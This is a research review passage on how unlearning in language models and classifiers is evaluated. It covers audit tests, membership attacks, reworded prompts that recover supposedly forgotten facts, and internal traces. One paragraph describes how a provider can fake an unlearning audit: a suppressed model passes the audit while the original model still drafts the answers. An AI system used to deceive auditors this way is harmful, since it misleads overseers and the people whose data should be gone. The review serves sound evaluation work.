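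Nobody is likely to retrain a frontier model just to check an unlearning method. In *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) add that a developer who had a retrained model would not need to unlearn anything. Yoon and colleagues therefore accept substitutes if the evaluator says what each one represents. They suggest repeating only the fine-tuning stage, retraining a smaller model, or using a copy saved before the forget set entered training.

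Retraining a model without the forget set takes little compute for a small fine-tune like TOFU's. Applying the results to a frontier model assumes that facts learned from a few questions at the end of training behave like facts spread through a huge pretraining corpus. The recency effect is one reason to doubt this. A copy saved before the model trained on the forget set was certainly not trained on that data, but it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards.

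Miao and colleagues try to correct for that later learning with held-out data. They start from the public model that the developer fine-tuned, and use GPT-4o-mini to pick out the words that matter in each reference answer. They record the probabilities of those words under the public and unlearned models, both for the forget set and for similar questions that neither model has seen. The KS gap on the unseen questions estimates how much the retained fine-tuning data changed the model. Subtracting it gives

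corrected gap = gap on forget set − gap on unseen questions

with a minimum of zero, and they convert this to a p-value. The method assumes that the forget data entered during fine-tuning, that the public model hadn't seen it, and that the held-out questions resemble it.

They checked the approximation by comparing its p-values with those from a real retrained model, using 100 random sets of unseen questions. They found one outlier in 200 comparisons with Phi-1.5 and none with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. But they tested the approximation only on retrained models and on models that had undergone no unlearning.

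The subtraction can give the wrong result for models in between. Suppose fine-tuning on the retained data raises the probabilities of plausible answers and shifts the curve by 0.3 in one direction, while suppression shifts it by 0.3 in the other direction on the forget set. The corrected gap is then zero, which counts as a perfect pass, although the true gap from the retrained model could be as large as 0.6. Failures are more trustworthy than passes, provided the estimate of the fine-tuning effect is sound.

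All six unlearning methods that Miao and colleagues tested failed. On the largest forget set with Llama 2, SimNPO raised the p-value by a factor of nearly 700 million, but only from 4 × 10^−51 to 3 × 10^−42. On the smallest set with Phi-1.5, several methods barely changed the p-value, so the unlearning may have been too weak.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, avoid using a second model. They reason that training examples jointly shape a model's weights, so the model's outputs for them should be related in a way that its outputs for unseen examples are not. Their test splits some of the forget set into random halves, feeds both to the model and calculates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is high when pairs of examples that are similar in one half match pairs that are similar in the other. They repeat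 this with 200 shuffles of one half, and do the same for a set of retained training examples and a set of examples the model never saw. The model passes if the forget set's scores look more like the unseen set's than the retained set's.

The dependence explanation doesn't fit the procedure very well, because shuffling destroys any link between particular examples in the two halves. The average HSIC over all shuffles depends only on how varied the outputs are within each half, so the test may be detecting that models give more clear-cut outputs for data they trained on.

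It can still work for that reason, and it was often accurate on image classifiers retrained without the forget set. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data removed, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.88 with 400 examples and 0.97 with 2,000. A smaller network scored 0.61 and 0.82. The next table shows results for unlearned versions of the ResNet-18, using groups of 1,000 examples.

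| Model | Accuracy on the forget set | Success rate of a membership attack | Forget-set groups that looked unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random labels | 99% | 0.29 | 84% |
| SalUn | 99% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Sparsity | 91% | 0.42 | 51% |
| Unroll | 99% | 0.30 | 3% |

Zhang and colleagues stress that Unroll resembles the retrained model in the membership attack but fails their test almost completely. Accuracy on the forget set already showed a difference, at 99% for Unroll and 93% for the retrained model. Training on random labels leaves accuracy nearly as high as Unroll's yet passes their test, so the pass is doubtful evidence of removal.

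The test also requires the auditor to have kept suitable reference data and the forget set to be large. One person's records might yield only 20 questions, as in TOFU, while the smallest group tested had 400 examples. Apart from one diffusion model, all the experiments used image classifiers, so the test's accuracy on language models is unknown. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test may fail to distinguish unlearning from general damage to the model.

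A provider could instead offer evidence from its own records. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) have the provider compare the log-probabilities of stored answers before and after unlearning. The audit succeeds if the drop is reliably larger for the forget set than for retained data. This requires the original model and an honest provider. It shows that unlearning affected the forget set more than the retained data, but not that the model now resembles a retrained one.

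Tiwary and colleagues also show that a provider can fake the evidence. They first train the model until the average log-probability per token of each forget-set answer has dropped by 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely. They then have the original model draft the replies to users, and use the gap between the two models to reject drafts that seem to contain forgotten content. The provider can then pass the audit while the model that learned the data still writes the answers.

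## What matching outputs would still miss

Even if an unlearned model's answers match a retrained model's across the tested prompts, within sampling error, one person's record could still leak without changing the average much. An untested prompt could also bring out the forgotten data, and traces of the data could remain inside the model without affecting the tested answers.

### One record among 400

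If two models gave every answer to every tested prompt with the same probability, neither could leak any record more than the other on those prompts. Evaluators usually report an average over the prompts, which gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose one TOFU question leaked as badly as in the original Varga model (90% of answers against 2%, a two-way distance of 5.44) and the other 399 matched perfectly. The average distance would be 0.014, and the average leak rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a difference that small, since changing only the random seed moved Cho and colleagues' retrained models much further apart on a single question. Reporting the worst questions alongside the average would help reveal such leaks.

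The best argument for keeping record-by-record measures comes from Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. Their framework, RULI, tests each record z against what is normal for that record. The evaluator trains dozens of extra "shadow" models with the same training and unlearning methods. Some train on z and then unlearn it, some never see z but unlearn other data, and some never see z and undergo no unlearning. The evaluator records each model's score on z, such as its confidence in the right label, and smooths each group's scores into a curve. An observed score s then gives two ratios:

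privacy ratio = p(s | trained on z, then unlearned it) / p(s | never saw z, unlearned other data)

efficacy ratio = p(s | trained on z, then unlearned it) / p(s | retrained without z)

A high privacy ratio suggests that z was once in the training data, which an outsider would want to know. A high efficacy ratio suggests that the score came from an unlearned model rather than a retrained one. Each record needs its own curves because a confidence of 60% might be normal for an unusual photograph but suspiciously low for an easy one.

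Naderloui and colleagues used 90 shadow models to attack image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They first ran an ordinary membership attack on trained models to find "vulnerable" records, which the models had strongly memorised, and "protected" records, which they had hardly memorised. The table shows how many unlearned records the privacy test caught when it wrongly flagged only 1% of records never used in training. Random guessing would catch 1%. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by repair training on the retain set, and NegGrad+ is a form of gradient difference. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with the original model only on the forget set.

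| Method | Random forget set | Mixed forget set, protected records | Mixed forget set, vulnerable records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA+ | 7% | 0% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 1.6% | 18.5% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Sparsity | 1% | 1.1% | 1.9% |

These figures are rough because they come from single runs with a few hundred targets each, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only a handful of mistakes. The pattern still matters to anyone with an unusual record. On the mixed forget set, GA+ and SCRUB are almost equally far from the retrained model in average accuracy (7.75 and 7.5 points), yet the attack caught vulnerable records more than twice as often after GA+. The other records in the batch can matter too, since the attack caught 6% of vulnerable records after GA+ when the forget set contained no others. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the updates over a mixed batch makes them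 too weak for strongly memorised records.

Averages also hid damage to data the models should have kept. The unlearned CIFAR-10 models correctly classified between 94% and 98% of all retained images but averaged 65% on the vulnerable ones, compared with 96% for the retrained model.

The two ratios can disagree. Over ten runs, the privacy test detected 1.4% of vulnerable records after the sparsity method, which prunes small weights and then fine-tunes, while the efficacy test detected 23.3%. An outsider would struggle to tell that those records had been in the training data, even though the model behaved differently on them than a retrained model did.

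RULI has been tested on text only on a small scale. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT2-small, and had them unlearn seven-token sequences. The efficacy test distinguished unlearned from retrained models with 85% to 90% accuracy, using the models' losses on those sequences rather than text the models generated. Naderloui and colleagues say that record-by-record attacks may be impractical for large language models. Such attacks also require knowledge of the training and unlearning methods, which an outsider may not have.

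### Questions nobody tested

A person who wants the forgotten information can reword the question. Cheng and colleagues used NPO to unlearn TOFU's 5% forget set from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, then asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The model gave a wrong name, Rashed Al-Kuwaiti. When they asked for the "complete name" of the "imaginary author" instead, it gave the right one, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

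The leak@k measure from Reisizadeh and colleagues would miss this if every draw used the first wording. In Cheng and colleagues' Fully Probabilistic Evaluation, a language model rewrites the question, the unlearned model answers each version several times, and the evaluator applies Scholten and colleagues' statistics to the pooled leakage scores. On Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model, this method found questions with leakage scores above 0.6, which sampling answers to the original wording had not identified as high-risk.

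*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) argues that NPO-type methods move probability from the target answer to closely related text. This may be one cause of such leaks, since the model could then still state the fact in other words.

The framework keeps a rewording only if the model's sampled answers are, on average, at least as probable as its answers to the original question. Cheng and colleagues chose this filter because confidence and leakage usually rose together, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. But the filter can discard a rewording that exposes a serious leak. For the unlearned Varga model, a sampled answer has an average probability of 0.62² + 0.30² + 0.08² = 0.48. If a rewording changed the probabilities of "teacher", "nurse" and "beekeeper" to 30%, 30% and 40%, the average would fall to 0.34. The framework would drop that rewording even though it leaks the secret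 five times as often.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods is also hard to interpret because it includes no retrained model. On the 5% forget set, the bound on mean word overlap was 0.27 for RMU, 0.16 for gradient difference and 0.08 for their own method, CEL. Part of CEL's training objective pushes the model towards meaningless answers about the forget set. A retrained model would make plausible guesses, which would share more words with the correct answers than meaningless ones do, so CEL's score, though the lowest, probably isn't the closest to a retrained model's.

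A reworded question still tests the same fact, but a model trained on a novel also learns about characters and settings that could appear in sentences the author never wrote. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) test whether unlearning metrics give the same result on such sentences as on the forget set. To find these sentences, they fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set and generate text that the fine-tuning makes more likely. They repeatedly rephrase this text to move it away from the forget set in the model's internal representation, then keep about 100 fluent sentences that the fine-tuning made noticeably more probable.

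They did this with three forget sets and three language models of seven or eight billion parameters, unlearning each set from each model with NPO and with RMU. They scored the forget set and the new sentences with seven metrics, including likelihood, membership tests and an adversarial search for prompts that make the model produce the text. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61%), the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. The table breaks down the comparisons by forget set.

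| Forget set | New sentences look less forgotten | New sentences look more forgotten | Similar scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Toxic comments | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| Biological weapons text | 15 | 7 | 20 |

The effect is very consistent for the novel and much weaker for the other two. Eight of the nine reversals come from one metric, which divides a text's likelihood score by a measure of how well the text compresses.

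The 61% result applies to hard cases, not to related text in general. Jia and colleagues selected sentences whose distance from the forget set was at least 1.5 times the typical distance between sentences within it. When they lowered that factor to 1, the differences shrank, and some nearly disappeared. They also had no retrained model for comparison, and they consider retraining impractical at this scale. Fine-tuning can make a sentence more likely even if a model not trained on the novel would also give it a fairly high probability.

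The missing comparison matters even more in Jia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, where an unlearned Llama 3 seemed to have forgotten a novel but not the fan fiction based on it. They had also trained the model on the fan fiction, which wasn't in the forget set, so a model retrained without the novel would still know the fan fiction. They say explicitly that they want to remove knowledge, as a copyright or safety claim might require, rather than particular training examples. Their sentences would be most useful to someone who wants to match a retrained model as extra prompts for comparing it with the unlearned one.

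### Traces inside the model

Two models can give the same answers and still work differently inside. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove this for classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. A classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer uses that list to score each class. If the list is longer than the number of classes, some changes to it leave every score the same. For example, a last layer that subtracts the second number from the first gives 2 for both (3, 1) and (5, 3). An unlearned model could therefore shift its representation of every forgotten picture and still match the retrained model's outputs exactly.

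The same trick usually wouldn't work in the last layer of a large language model, because the model has many more possible tokens than that layer's representation has numbers. Earlier layers could still differ without changing the answers.

Yong and colleagues then looked for such differences in a ResNet-18 classifier that had unlearned one class of CIFAR-10. They trained ten models without that class to see how much retrained models vary. The similarity score in the table, centred kernel alignment, compares how two models arrange the same pictures relative to one another, and 1 is a perfect match. For the *linear probe* in the last column, they trained a new last layer on all the classes, kept the other layers frozen, and checked how often the probe recognised the forgotten class.

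| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Similarity to retrained models | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 0.58 | 98% |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 45% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 46% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 70% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 75% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.63 | 83% |

Similarity between pairs of retrained models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84, so all four unlearned models fall well outside normal variation. However, which of the four is best depends on the internal measure used. SCRUB nearly matches the retrained model on the probe, but its similarity to the retrained model is lower than the original model's. POUR-P has the highest similarity of the four but the worst probe result.

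Only the proof covers models whose outputs match completely; the experiments don't show that these traces would remain in such models. An accuracy of 0% on the forgotten class is a much weaker condition, since it doesn't measure which wrong answers a model gives or how confidently it gives them. A membership attack succeeded on 4% of the forgotten pictures with the Amnesiac model and 26% with the retrained one, so a closer look at the outputs would already have found a difference.

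Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show that changing only a classifier's last layer can be enough to lower its accuracy on the forgotten classes. When they applied existing unlearning methods to that layer alone, accuracy on both the forgotten and retained classes was comparable to that from full unlearning. They also probed models unlearned in the usual way. The next table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. The unlearned models' own accuracy on those classes was below 6% in every case shown.

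| Removed classes | Original | Retrained | Random labels | SalUn | SCRUB | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94% | 77% | 92% | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75% | 85% | 79% | 78% | 72% | 67% |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66% | 30% | 58% | 57% | 57% | 55% |

Gao and colleagues take high probe accuracy as a sign that the information is still there, but on CIFAR-100 the probe recognised the missing class more often in the retrained model, which had never seen it, than in the original or any of the unlearned models. What a model learns from other classes can be enough for a probe to pick out a new one, given labelled examples. The Tiny-ImageNet result is stronger evidence of residual memorisation, because all four unlearned models score about 25 points above the retrained one.

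The baseline also depends on the experiment. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, Gao and colleagues measured a probe accuracy of 77% on the retrained model, while Yong and colleagues measured 45%. A probe result therefore means little without a retrained model probed in the same way.

These results come from image classifiers that had to forget whole classes. Yong and colleagues found similar mismatches with larger image collections, a bigger network and a vision transformer, but we can't infer from their numbers how strong the traces would be in a model that generates text or pictures. Traces matter because further training can bring back knowledge that unlearning only suppressed.

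### When weights and behaviour disagree

For language models, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare internal and behavioural evidence directly. TRIAGE measures how sensitive the model's loss on a set of texts is to each weight:

sensitivity of weight i = average over the texts of (∂loss / ∂weight i)²

It then calculates the percentage by which the whole list of sensitivities has changed from before unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou do this for the forget set, for neighbouring material that the model should keep, and for general text. Subtracting the change on neighbouring material from the change on the forget set gives a gap, which should be positive if unlearning mostly affected its target.

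They tested 12 unlearning methods on four language models, the largest being Qwen3-32B. For Llama 3.1 8B and WMDP, they also calculated a matching gap in behaviour, which is the relative drop in accuracy on WMDP questions minus the drop on ordinary questions about virology, college biology and computer security. The table shows six of the methods.

| Method | Gap in weight sensitivity | Gap in accuracy |
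|---|---|---|
| RMU | +1.0 | +20.5 |
| Adaptive RMU | −0.2 | +4.7 |
| SimNPO | −5.1 | +9.1 |
| NPO | −6.2 | +13.0 |
| DPO | −10.2 | +2.7 |
| Gradient ascent | −2.7 | −2.3 |

NPO was fairly selective when judged by accuracy, but weight sensitivity showed that it disturbed the neighbouring material twice as much as its target. Across all 12 methods, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the sensitivity gap was −0.13. With so few methods, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.48, which rules out close agreement but not moderate agreement. The two measures did agree about severe damage. Four methods, including gradient ascent, greatly changed the sensitivities on general text and also ruined general accuracy.

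When the two measures disagree, we can't tell from that alone which is right. DPO changed the sensitivities on neighbouring material by 17.8%, but accuracy there fell by only 6.6%. The update may have caused damage that multiple-choice questions don't detect, or it may have changed the weights with little effect on what the model can do. Ataee and Triantafillou treat such cases as a reason to run more behavioural tests.

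Measuring the weights can't replace those tests, partly because TRIAGE measures change from the original model, not distance from a retrained one. On TOFU, most unlearning runs barely changed the sensitivities. The unlearning may have failed, or removing a few fictitious authors learned in a short fine-tune may require only a tiny change. An evaluator would have to question the model to find out which.
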